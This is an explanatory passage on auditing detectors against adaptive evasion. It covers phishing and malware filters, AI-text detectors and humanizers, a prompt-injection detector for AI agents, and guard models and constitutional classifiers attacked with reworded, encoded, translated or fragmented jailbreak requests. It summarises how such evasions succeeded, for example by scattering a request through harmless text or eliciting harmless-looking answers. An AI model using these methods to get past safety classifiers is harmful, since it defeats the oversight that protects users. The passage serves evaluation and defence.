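How much an auditor can learn from each query depends on their access to the filter. An auditor who sees only the filter's decisions learns whether it flagged a trial email. An auditor who also sees scores can tell that a change lowered the score from, say, 0.9 to 0.8, and can keep that change even though the filter still flags the email. An auditor with full access to the filter's internals can calculate which changes would lower the score most.

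A disguised input that fools the classifier counts as a miss whatever access the auditor had, and it's more worrying if the auditor had little. If the auditor saw only the classifier's decisions and found no successful disguise, the result supports a claim of robustness only against senders with similar access, budget and skill. A failed search by an auditor who could see scores covers more senders, since those who see only decisions have less information. But a sender may not need to query the classifier at all. Carlini and Wagner trained a substitute for one detection system on separate data and altered images of handwritten digits until the images fooled the substitute. About 90% of those images also fooled the original.

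A failed search with full access to a classifier's internals is in principle the strongest evidence that the classifier is robust, since anyone with less access should do no better, but this holds only for the best possible search, and the auditor may have run a poor one. Carlini and Wagner ran into this problem with a detector that ran an image classifier many times, with random parts of it switched off, and flagged images for which the answers varied. Their first attack used full knowledge of the detector, which still caught 60% of the altered images. The attack had failed because the quantity it minimized was badly scaled, and a revised attack succeeded 98% of the time.

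Auditors can guard against this by running several kinds of search. Zaro's score-based search tried only the largest allowed increase and decrease for each feature. Detectors built from decision trees change their output at particular feature values, which this kind of search can miss. Zaro therefore added a search of values on both sides of these switching points, and the detection rates barely changed. For the two tree-based detectors, Zaro also used an exact method that looks for any successful combination of changes within the allowed limits, which confirmed the earlier results. Exact searches are not practical for every detector.

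The auditor should combine the searches item by item. If one search gets emails 1 to 30 out of 100 past the filter and another gets emails 31 to 60 past it, the detection rate is 70% against each search alone. A sender who tries both would lower it to 40%. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends reporting the result of the best attack on each item.

An outside auditor often can't get full access to a model's internals without the developer's cooperation. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list access to AI systems, including their internals, among the capacities that AI governance needs. They add that better methods for evaluating models from the outside could make third-party audits more thorough.

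### Why one adaptive test may not be enough

In 2017, almost nobody who proposed a defense for image classifiers tested it against an attacker who knew about it. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against both attackers who knew about them and attackers who didn't. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digit images when the attacker was unaware of it. When the attacker had full access to its internals, every attempt succeeded, and the images needed only about 10% more alteration. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed, even against an unaware attacker.

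Researchers responded by adding adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that about a third of new defenses had one in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defenses, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive test, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They used only well-known techniques and stayed within the threat models the designers had chosen.

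Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat another defense, without adapting it to the new one. Some defenses also made it hard to calculate useful changes to the input from the model's internals, so a search that used only scores or decisions could do better. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single attack strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses and that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Fomin cites late-2025 work in which adaptive attacks also got past twelve defenses for language models.

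### Human effort and the worst family

If adaptive testing can't be fully automated, its results depend on the people who do it. The auditor therefore records how many hours skilled testers need to get the first working phishing email past the filter, much as Anthropic has counted the hours testers spent attacking its safety classifiers. Without this record, a filter that testers bypass in ten minutes would get the same "failed" result as one that takes them three weeks.

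If no tester succeeds, the hours worked still put an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose ten testers work for 40 hours each without success. If success is equally likely in every hour, the rule of three from the clean-run calculation gives at most one success per 133 hours, with 95% confidence. But testers get better as they learn about the filter, so success may be more likely in the next 400 hours than in the first 400.

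The first success may also take much more work than later ones. Pierazzi and colleagues had to develop a method and write software before they could disguise any malware. After that, the software took only a few minutes on average to produce each app that their target detector missed. An auditor should report the effort required for both the first success and later ones, because a criminal group can reuse the work behind its first success across thousands of emails.

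Finally, the auditor reports the detection rate for the worst family alongside the mean. In the invented table above, the mean held-out rate is 60%, but a sender who discovers that the filter is weak on pictures would be detected only 20% of the time. The mean also depends on which families the auditor included. Adding three easy families, each detected 95% of the time, would raise the mean from 60% to 73% without improving the filter.

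An audit should report the worst family's sample size along with its rate. Zaro's smallest family had 32 items for testing in each run, so one extra miss would change its rate by about three percentage points. When an auditor compares many small families, one may look bad by chance, so it's worth collecting more items from that family before drawing conclusions.

### A worked case: malicious instructions in text

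*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses both fixed and adaptive tests on a detector that protects AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. If it reads a web page where someone has planted an instruction to send money to a stranger, it may obey. The detector scores each sentence of a text and removes the ones it flags before the agent reads the rest. Because the same instruction can be harmless in one context and malicious in another, the score depends on what the user asked for and how much the sentence changes a numerical summary of the whole text.

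In the threat model, the attacker doesn't know the detector or its threshold but can try out texts on the protected agent and see what happens. The fixed test used a standard attack text from a public benchmark called AgentDojo. In the adaptive test, another language model rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using the outcome of every attempt as feedback. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal, for the new detector, three other filters and an agent without any defense:

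| Defense | Attack success, fixed test | Attack success, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| Segment | 53.8% | 22.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| Context-aware detector | 0.0% | 8.0% |

Attack success can be lower than the miss rate, because some instructions that a detector misses do no harm. Even the agent without a defense resisted about 40% of the standard attacks.

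No attack in the fixed test succeeded against PIGuard or the context-aware detector, but the adaptive test shows a clear difference between them. However, the adaptive test's six rounds of rewriting evidently didn't always find the strongest attack. With no defense in place, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the standard text, which an attacker could simply have kept. For Segment, the fixed test gives the more realistic figure, and a more persistent attacker might well succeed more than 8.0% of the time against the context-aware detector.

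The averages also hide differences between types of task. Adaptive attacks against PIGuard succeeded 26.7% of the time on average across three groups of tasks, but on banking tasks they succeeded 56.2% of the time, compared with 67.4% without a defense. The context-aware detector did worst on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time. All these figures come from agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and inexpensive model, though two other models gave broadly similar results.

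Liu and colleagues then tried to harden their detector by training it on paraphrases of malicious instructions. A language model wrote the paraphrases in seven styles, without feedback from the detector. The success rate of adaptive attacks on AgentDojo fell from 8.0% to 3.8% when the paraphrases had a weight of 1% in training, and to zero at a weight of 5%. Training on simple paraphrases thus helped against much more targeted attacks that the detector had never seen.

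The extra training also made the detector remove more harmless sentences that the agent needed. With no attack present, the agent completed 57.6% of its tasks with the original detector, 50.5% at a weight of 1%, and 41.7% at 5%. At 5%, it completed over a quarter fewer tasks than with the original detector, though Liu and colleagues describe the loss from reaching zero as modest.

Task completion fell much more on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with tools and tasks that the detector's training data didn't cover. At a weight of 5%, adaptive attack success fell from 8.6% to 1.6%, but task completion fell from 36.7% to 3.3%. At 10%, the agent completed no tasks. An auditor who reported only attack success would have ranked this version above the original.

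Liu and colleagues also tried a kind of training that needs less computation, in which they altered the numbers that represent a sentence instead of the sentence itself. The altered numbers may not correspond to any real sentence, which would make them a poor basis for measuring detection, but training on them worked almost as well as training on the paraphrases. With either method, the best weight depended on the task. On banking tasks, a fairly large weight made attacks much rarer and barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. On tasks involving the software platform GitHub, the agent completed far fewer tasks for only a small gain in security.

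## Detectors of machine-written text and of malware

A student who rewords a machine-written essay and a criminal who rewrites a malicious program both want to change the detector's input without making it useless for their purpose. The essay must still answer the question, and the program must still steal passwords.

### What the detectors read

Some detectors of machine-written text measure how predictable the words are. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much this varies across a text. After "The weather was nice, so we went to the", a language model gives "beach" a high probability, and a text full of such likely words looks machine-written. If a student writes "so off we trotted to the dunes" instead, the meaning hardly changes, but the words become harder to predict.

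Other detectors learn the style of machine-written text from labelled examples. Their developers typically collect human texts from before 2022 and have a language model write its own version of each one, so that the two versions differ mainly in style. The commercial detector Pangram works this way. According to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, Pangram's founder has called it a black box, so users can't check which features led to a verdict. Rewriting can defeat such a detector by producing a style that its training examples didn't cover.

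A malware detector can examine a file without running it, which is called static analysis. It may read the raw bytes, the file's structure, or the list of system functions that the program calls, for instance to open files or contact a server. A programmer can change many of these features without changing what the program does, for example by renaming a variable or adding instructions that have no effect.

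Dynamic analysis instead runs the program and watches what it does. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, has to do a lot of encrypting however its code is written. In *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning*, Aboelmagd, Ahasan and colleagues (2026) look for the resulting spikes in processor activity. The detector has to find these spikes before the ransomware has encrypted many files, but constant detailed monitoring slows the computer. Their system therefore starts with static analysis and monitors only the programs that this flags. Ransomware that the first stage misses is never monitored, so they train that stage on obfuscated programs.

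### Rewriting tools and the policy cap

MIT Technology Review's *AI-text detection tools are really easy to fool* (2023) describes a test in which 14 tools recognized 74% of texts by ChatGPT, but only 42% after light editing or paraphrasing.

Newer detectors differ much more from one another. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels, and had four language models each write a matching passage for each of them. They then ran all the machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites such text to look human.

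Before rewriting, each commercial detector missed at most 7% of the machine-written passages in every combination of genre and language model. After rewriting, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%, Originality.ai between 2% and 21%, and Pangram at most 5%. An older open-source detector was of little use even before rewriting, since it wrongly flagged at least 31% of human passages in every genre.

This is good evidence that Pangram could detect text rewritten by StealthGPT at its default setting, but not that it could catch a student who tries several tools and checks each result with a detector. StealthGPT also damaged some of the texts. In one of the paper's examples, it rewrote an article about a failed vote in the North Dakota Senate and blamed the outcome partly on "a recent court loss" that the article didn't mention. Such an error would make the text unusable for a newspaper, though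 a student might not notice it.

The error rates for unaltered text are also somewhat lower than they would be in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages that they tested it on. A school that doesn't know which essays are machine-written can't tune the threshold this way. With the tuned thresholds, Originality.ai missed at most 4% of the passages by the language model Claude Opus 4 in any genre, but with a threshold of 0.5 it missed 37% of them.

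Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution choosing a detector set a policy cap, the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. The institution then compares detectors at that rate. Dugan and colleagues compared detectors at 5%, but a university that might punish students would want a much lower cap.

With false positives capped at 0.5% of human passages, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of the unaltered text from any of the four models, Originality.ai missed between 1% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of it. GPTZero had apparently given its highest score to about 14 of the 1,992 human passages, or 0.7%, so it could stay under the cap only by flagging nothing. With a cap of 1%, it missed at most 3%. Jabarian and Imas calculated these figures only for unaltered text, and a strict cap could reduce detection much more on rewritten text.

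Their strictest cap, 0.01%, is too low to check with 1,992 human passages, because a single false alarm makes a rate of 0.05%. Even with no false alarms, the test could only show that the rate is below about 0.15%. At 0.15%, a university that screens 50,000 human-written essays a year would wrongly flag about 75 of them.

### Imitating a particular author

Epoch AI tested a different kind of concealment on the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all written before ChatGPT's release. For each author, it gave each of three recent language models five of that author's passages and had it write a new one in the same style. It also had each model write a passage on the same topic from a short, plain prompt. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages.

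The detectors missed at most two of the plain passages. Among the imitations, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. All three did worst on scientific writing:

| Detector | Rewritten by StealthGPT (Jabarian and Imas) | Style imitation, all genres (Epoch AI) | Style imitation, scientific writing (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–5% missed | 10% missed | 25% missed |
| GPTZero | 26–77% missed | 11% missed | 24% missed |
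| Originality.ai | 2–21% missed | 18% missed | 29% missed |

Epoch AI counted a text as missed when Pangram or GPTZero called it "mixed", meaning partly human and partly machine-written. If "mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's overall miss rate falls to 6% and GPTZero's to 9%. Pangram had the worst single result, missing 16 of 33 scientific imitations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. With so few passages, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between a third and two thirds.

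Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. If the passages are independent trials, zero false alarms in 495 supports an upper bound of 0.6% on the false-alarm rate. But each author contributed five passages, and if a detector tends to judge all of an author's work alike, the sample is closer to 99 independent trials and the bound is closer to 3%.

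The two studies measured different things, so their seemingly conflicting results for Pangram are not directly comparable. StealthGPT rewords a finished text (obfuscation), whereas the models in Epoch AI's test imitated one person's style from the start (mimicry). GPTZero's results suggest that a detector can handle one much better than the other, although its developers also had about a year to improve it between the two studies.

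The studies also differ in genre, since Jabarian and Imas included no scientific writing. Without the scientific passages, Pangram missed 5 of Epoch AI's 198 imitations (2.5%), which is within the range Jabarian and Imas found for rewritten text. Scientific writing therefore accounts for most of the apparent disagreement about Pangram.

The commercial detectors may have difficulty with scientific prose more because of what they were trained on than because of the prose itself. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained detectors on abstracts of scientific papers and usually classified more than 89% of single sentences correctly, as long as the test sentences came from the same language model as the training examples. The formulaic way people write scientific papers could still contribute to the difficulty by making human and machine-written papers overlap more, which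 would lower the total variation limit for every detector.

### Adapting a detector during use

Ren and colleagues also ran an adaptive test in which an AI coding agent searched for rewriting instructions that would get machine-written abstracts past a particular detector. The agent saw the detector's verdicts and revised its instructions until the texts passed consistently. Pangram caught 96% of ordinary machine-written abstracts but only 27% of the disguised ones.

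They argue that any detector that stays fixed after its release has this weakness, because the concealing party can study it before acting. Their remedy is test-time adaptation, in which the detector keeps learning from the unlabelled texts that people submit. They give the example of two professors who asked their students to admit to using AI and noticed that an unusual number of the replies contained the phrase "sincerely apologize". One such reply would prove little, but many suggest that the students had a language model write their apologies.

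Their main method trains the detector on some texts known to be human and a set of unlabelled ones. The detector learns to accept all the known human texts while rejecting as many of the unlabelled texts as possible. Because the human texts in the unlabelled set resemble the known ones, the detector can't reject them without also rejecting known ones. It therefore learns to reject the machine-written texts, provided that some learnable pattern separates them from human writing.

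The paper's summary compares Pangram's detection rate of 27% with the adapting detector's 93.3%, which Zewe calls "accuracy" in an article for MIT News. The two rates come from different tests. Pangram judged whole abstracts, couldn't adapt, and raised almost no false alarms. The adapting detector judged single sentences after learning from unlabelled samples of the same disguise.

In each of three rounds, the agent attacked a detector and the researchers retrained it. The last round gives a fairer comparison because both detectors used the same kind of neural network and judged single sentences. The ordinary detector, which had trained on labelled examples from the earlier rounds, caught 49.2% of the disguised sentences, and the adapting one caught 99%. Their overall scores imply that each wrongly flagged about 10% of human-written sentences. If one sentence in ten were machine-written,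 nearly half of the adapting detector's flags would be false alarms.

Adaptation also needs enough similar texts to learn from. In these experiments, three quarters of the unlabelled sentences were machine-written, although Ren and colleagues report that much smaller amounts also worked. When the adapting detector had no fresh samples of the disguise, the agent defeated it too. Like pooling, the method therefore suits a large platform better than a teacher with one essay. It would probably work less well if every student used a different disguise. Ren and colleagues add that someone could try to mislead the detector by submitting texts chosen to teach it the wrong pattern.

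Detectors can also become outdated when nobody is hiding anything. When the language model GPT 5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of its abstracts as fully or partly machine-written. A new version of Pangram in May did much better. Human writing also changes. A detector trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020. A detector that adapted over time still wrongly flagged only about 10%, but it was worse at catching machine-written sentences.

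### Malicious Python packages

Python programmers download packages of code from PyPI, a public repository where criminals sometimes upload malicious ones. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, tested how well static detectors find these packages, using a dataset of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 harmless ones. They applied six kinds of obfuscation to the malicious packages, including encoding pieces of text, renaming functions and adding useless code.

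This was an adaptive test as well. A search program saw the score that a detector gave to each altered package and kept looking for combinations of changes that lowered it. The changes preserve a program's behavior by design, and the team checked this on some real malicious packages. The table gives the detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Detector | Original packages | Obfuscated packages |
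|---|---|---|
| GuardDog (fixed rules) | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Decision tree | 69.1% | 4.6% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| XGBoost | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| XGBoost after adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a package's features, and the random forest and XGBoost combine many such trees. XGBoost did best, but its detection rate fell from about 95% to 24%. The team then used adversarial training, adding obfuscated packages to the training data. The retrained detector caught 86.8% of the packages produced by a new search against it.

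The gain from adversarial training nearly disappeared on real uploads. Over 80 days in late 2024, PyPI received 122,398 new packages and updates, of which the team identified 354 as malicious. At a 1% false-alarm rate, XGBoost caught 242 of these without adversarial training and 246 with it, finding six more obfuscated packages and two fewer unobfuscated ones. Only about a quarter of the malicious packages that either version found were obfuscated in any of the ways the team had studied, so the extra training had little to improve.

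Well-hidden malicious packages may also be missing from these counts. The team identified malicious packages from two public databases and by inspecting the packages that the detectors flagged. A malicious package that neither method found would count as harmless, so the true detection rates could be lower than the reported 68% and 69%.

Training on recent real examples helped more than adversarial training on artificial ones. In a second collection, which contained 216 malicious uploads from spring 2025, the original detector caught 147. It caught 153 with adversarial training, 167 when the uploads from 2024 were added to its training data instead, and 180 with both.

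At this setting, the best version still raised 781 false alarms in 37 days. PyPI had already abandoned an earlier malware scanner because it raised too many false alarms. With the false-alarm rate lowered to 0.1%, the detector raised about two false alarms a day and found about two and a half malicious packages, roughly 42% of the known ones.

### Packing

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine that restores the program in memory when it is run. Packing hides most of the original code and its function calls from a static detector, which can examine only the routine and a block of data that looks almost random. Software companies also use packing for legitimate reasons, such as making a download smaller or protecting their code from being copied.

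A detector may nevertheless learn to recognize packing instead of malicious behavior. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 malicious programs in its training data are packed, but only 100 of the 1,000 harmless ones are. A detector that flags every packed program would have a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on this data without using any information about what the programs do. At a company where half of the harmless software is packed, its false-alarm rate would be 50%, and it would miss all malware that isn't packed. The malware detector that relied on the address of Google's app store had learned a similar shortcut.

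The Python study has a related weakness. Montaruli and colleagues obfuscated only malicious packages, both for training and testing. A detector could therefore have done well on the test by learning to flag obfuscation itself, which may explain part of the rise from 24% to 86.8%.

The results on real uploads give some support to this suspicion. The best version was trained on only a fifth of the available obfuscated packages. A version trained on all of them caught 41% of the malicious uploads from 2024, compared with 68% without adversarial training. Montaruli and colleagues suspect that adversarial training can make a detector fit obfuscated packages too closely, at the expense of plain ones. A more direct test would be to obfuscate harmless packages in the same ways and count how many the detector flags.

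### Comparing Windows detectors

A company choosing a malware detector also needs to know how quickly it works and how long it stays accurate. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 static detectors of Windows malware on both. They trained all the detectors on the same data because earlier studies had used different programs and settings, which made their results hard to compare.

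Some detectors in the benchmark use features chosen by experts, such as the functions a program calls and statistics about its bytes. Others are neural networks that learn directly from the raw bytes, sometimes by treating the file as an image. The benchmark also includes detectors with robustness certificates.

Ponte and colleagues measured how well each detector performed on ordinary test programs and on programs collected five years after the training data, and how long it took to judge a program. To test resistance to concealment, they altered malware by anywhere from a few bytes to several megabytes and plotted the detection rate against the size of the change. They used the area under this curve as the robustness score, so a detector that failed after a few changed bytes scored much lower than one that failed only after large additions.

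Right after training, the neural networks were about as accurate as the detectors that used expert-chosen features, but most of the networks did worse on later programs or on altered ones. Networks that treated programs as images did poorly on most measures. A buyer who looked only at a test on recent, unaltered malware could easily choose the wrong product. Ponte and colleagues combine the four measures into one ranking, but a company worried mainly about deliberate concealment should look at the robustness score separately. None of the 30 detectors runs the programs it judges, so the ranking doesn't cover antivirus products that also monitor how programs behave.

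### Known and new kinds of concealment

Training on disguised examples improved detection of similar disguises in both fields, but there is weaker evidence that it helps against new kinds. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) report that a text detector trained on the output of some humanizers also recognized text from others, and from a language model they had trained to evade it. All three work for the company that makes Pangram. The independent test by Jabarian and Imas fits their claim, although Pangram may already have been trained on text from StealthGPT.

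Ren and colleagues found that such training makes evasion harder but does not prevent it. Their coding agent needed more attempts against each retrained detector, but eventually evaded every one. The added difficulty may stop a student who tries only one humanizer, but a company that sells humanized text can reuse one method that works for all its customers.

The 86.8% for Python packages comes from tests on new combinations of the six kinds of obfuscation the detector had trained on. A test on families held out of training might well give a lower figure, as it did for the network-intrusion detectors in Zaro's study.

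## Safety classifiers facing reworded and encoded requests

A disguised request to a chatbot only has to keep its meaning, unlike a disguised malicious program, which still has to run. Companies that offer language models screen conversations with safety classifiers. An input classifier scores the user's request before the model responds, and an output classifier scores the model's answer. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models trained for the task, known as guard models.

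Suppose a book club runs a chatbot about a mystery novel and wants a classifier to stop it from revealing the murderer. Blocking every message that contains the murderer's name would block harmless questions about the character and miss answers that identify the murderer without using the name. The classifier has to distinguish requests for the murderer's identity from other questions about the book. Classifiers for dangerous topics have the same difficulty, because a question about how a poison affects the body may come from a nursing student.

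Users commonly conceal a request in four ways. Rewording keeps the meaning and can also make the request resemble a harmless one, which is mimicry. Encoding replaces ordinary text with another representation that the model can still read. A user can also write in another language, or split the request across a conversation so that each message contains little of it, which is a form of dilution. All four work only if the model can still understand the request and the user can use the answer.

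### Familiar and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but it classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly, compared with 91.0% of the public ones.

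Accuracy is misleading here because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A guard model that flags almost nothing gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so its accuracy is higher on the public set even if it's equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both. The published totals are detailed enough to estimate the detection rates separately. The table gives ranges because it's uncertain how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

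| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Estimated detection rate, public prompts | Estimated detection rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy on the new prompts, but it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B, by contrast, became much worse at detecting harmful prompts.

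Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary professional work. On the 28 that used a business setting, even the best guard model was right only 25% of the time. The public prompts were usually more explicit, and some guard models may have seen them in training, though Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The results show that a high score on public prompts is weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones. Network-intrusion detection has a similar gap between random and held-out splits. Because the new prompts were few and their author chose styles that seemed likely to succeed, the results don't show how often ordinary attackers would get through.

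Two guard models also sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. An operator who shows a guard model's output to users could therefore deliver the harmful text that the guard was supposed to block.

### Rewording that flips the label

A simple test of whether a classifier responds to meaning is to reword a text and see whether the verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran this test on six guard models in *Guarding the Meaning*. They reworded answers rather than requests, used a language model to filter out rewordings that changed the meaning, and counted an answer as flipped if at least one rewording got the opposite label.

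Guard models changed their labels for fewer than 1% of the answers they had confidently labeled safe, but for 36% to 75% of those they had confidently labeled unsafe, depending on the model. Someone trying to get a flagged text past the guard may therefore need to try only a few rewordings, even without knowing how the guard works.

The true rates could be lower, since some of the rewordings probably changed the meaning. When the researchers tested their filter on a standard set of sentence pairs, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their own working standard for closeness in meaning. The "confidently unsafe" groups also seem to have contained few answers, given rates such as 50%, 60% and 75%.

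Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all rewordings of an answer similar scores. The average flip rate of the larger Granite Guardian model fell from 28% to 9%, and its accuracy on a separate safety test rose slightly. On styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, all six models flipped fewer of their "confidently unsafe" verdicts, but three flipped more of their "confidently safe" ones, which created new false alarms. The experiment didn't include an adaptive test.

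Unlike the study of malicious Python packages, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) disguised harmless items as well as harmful ones, altering both kinds of Russian request in the same eight ways. The paper's own guard model missed 4.1% of the harmful requests before the changes and 12.3% after, and its false-alarm rate rose from 5.3% to 13.9%.

The model did worst on requests rewritten in an informal style, which its training hadn't covered, and missed 31% of them. Over several rounds of retraining, changes repeatedly helped it catch more disguised harmful requests but made it flag more disguised harmless ones, or reduced these false alarms but made it miss more harmful requests. Twelve of the 15 guard models in the main comparison, which included models from other developers, also missed more harmful requests when the requests were disguised.

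The developers ran these tests themselves, and most of the test sets had influenced the model's development. Oblakov and colleagues kept one set aside until the model was finished. On that set, the model wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% on the main development set. The replies continued role-play that had begun as an attempt to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The model may have been reacting to their style.

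Translating a harmful request into another language does not always make a model more likely to answer it unsafely. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of well-known language models. In 22 configurations, the model was more likely to give an unsafe answer in English than in languages with little training data, such as Swahili or Javanese. Many configurations were the same model with different settings, and the 22 included all 16 configurations of Grok. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The study measured whether the models themselves refused, so a separate classifier might show a different pattern.

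### Decoding the request first

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, fast filter that turns a prompt into 384 numbers representing its meaning and computes a score from them. Before doing this, the filter checks for one common encoding and converts any encoded text back to plain text. Of 100 harmful prompts in that encoding, the filter caught 7 without the decoding step and all 100 with it.

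This is a large gain for a step that takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, but it covers only an encoding the designers already knew about. Zero misses in 100 prompts supports a miss rate of at most about 3%, and only for similar prompts in the same encoding. The test included no encoded harmless text, which programmers often paste into chatbots.

Decoding didn't help with a second class of disguise, in which the attacker splits up a harmful request and places it inside a harmless-looking template. The filter caught none of 60 such prompts at its default threshold of 0.25. At 0.03, it reportedly caught all 60 and raised no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts.

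There are good reasons to doubt the result at the lower threshold. Ahmed and colleagues chose that threshold by trying several values on the same 60 prompts. They also write that most of these prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss. In their main test, about one in twenty of the filter's flags was a false alarm even at a threshold of 0.25, so a much lower threshold should produce more false alarms unless the harmless prompts were different.

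The language model also has to recover the meaning of an encoded or broken-up request to answer it. The hidden signal may therefore reappear in the answer, where an output classifier can look for it.

### Judging the answer together with the request

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this idea in classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model writes many example requests and answers for each item on the list, and software then translates, rewords or otherwise disguises them. One classifier trains on the requests and another on the answers. The second updates its score with every token and can stop an answer partway through.

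Sharma and colleagues mainly aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer most of the restricted questions in a field. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten test questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a method that got the prototype to answer all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have used it. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the model's refusal rate and blocked 95% of automated attacks of kinds not used in its training, but the human testers had not attacked that version.

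*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses found in further testing. The input classifier often missed a request when attackers scattered its pieces through harmless material. They could also get the model to answer in wording that looked harmless to an output classifier that hadn't seen the request.

If a reader asks the book club's chatbot whether the butler did it and the chatbot replies "Yes", a classifier that sees only the reply cannot tell what the chatbot confirmed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then keeps checking the answer, together with the conversation so far, as the model writes it. This also helps when a request is scattered in pieces, because the model often reassembles them as it answers.

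The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so the team added a cheaper first stage. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which determines whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so the team could set that stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. Together with newer models and other efficiency gains, this cut the cost to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

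The testers in the bounty program found no single method that got this two-stage system to answer all eight of the questions then in use. But a footnote in the paper reports that expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore didn't show that the system could withstand more capable attackers.

### Reading the model's internal activations

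The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. While a language model writes, it computes internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for harmful content. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one openly available model, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

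A single odd token could push the score over the threshold, so the team trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens at a time. They also trained it to focus on the parts of a text with the strongest evidence of harm. Otherwise, it might learn to treat a harmless opening as suspicious because some harmful answers begin the same way.

The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The combined score works better than either alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The combined system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier.

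In a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. Since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. Most flags could still be wrong. If 10 queries in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their own version of the older system refused only 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement over that version is much smaller. Scientists may also have harmless requests refused more often than the average user, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

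### Counting failures per query

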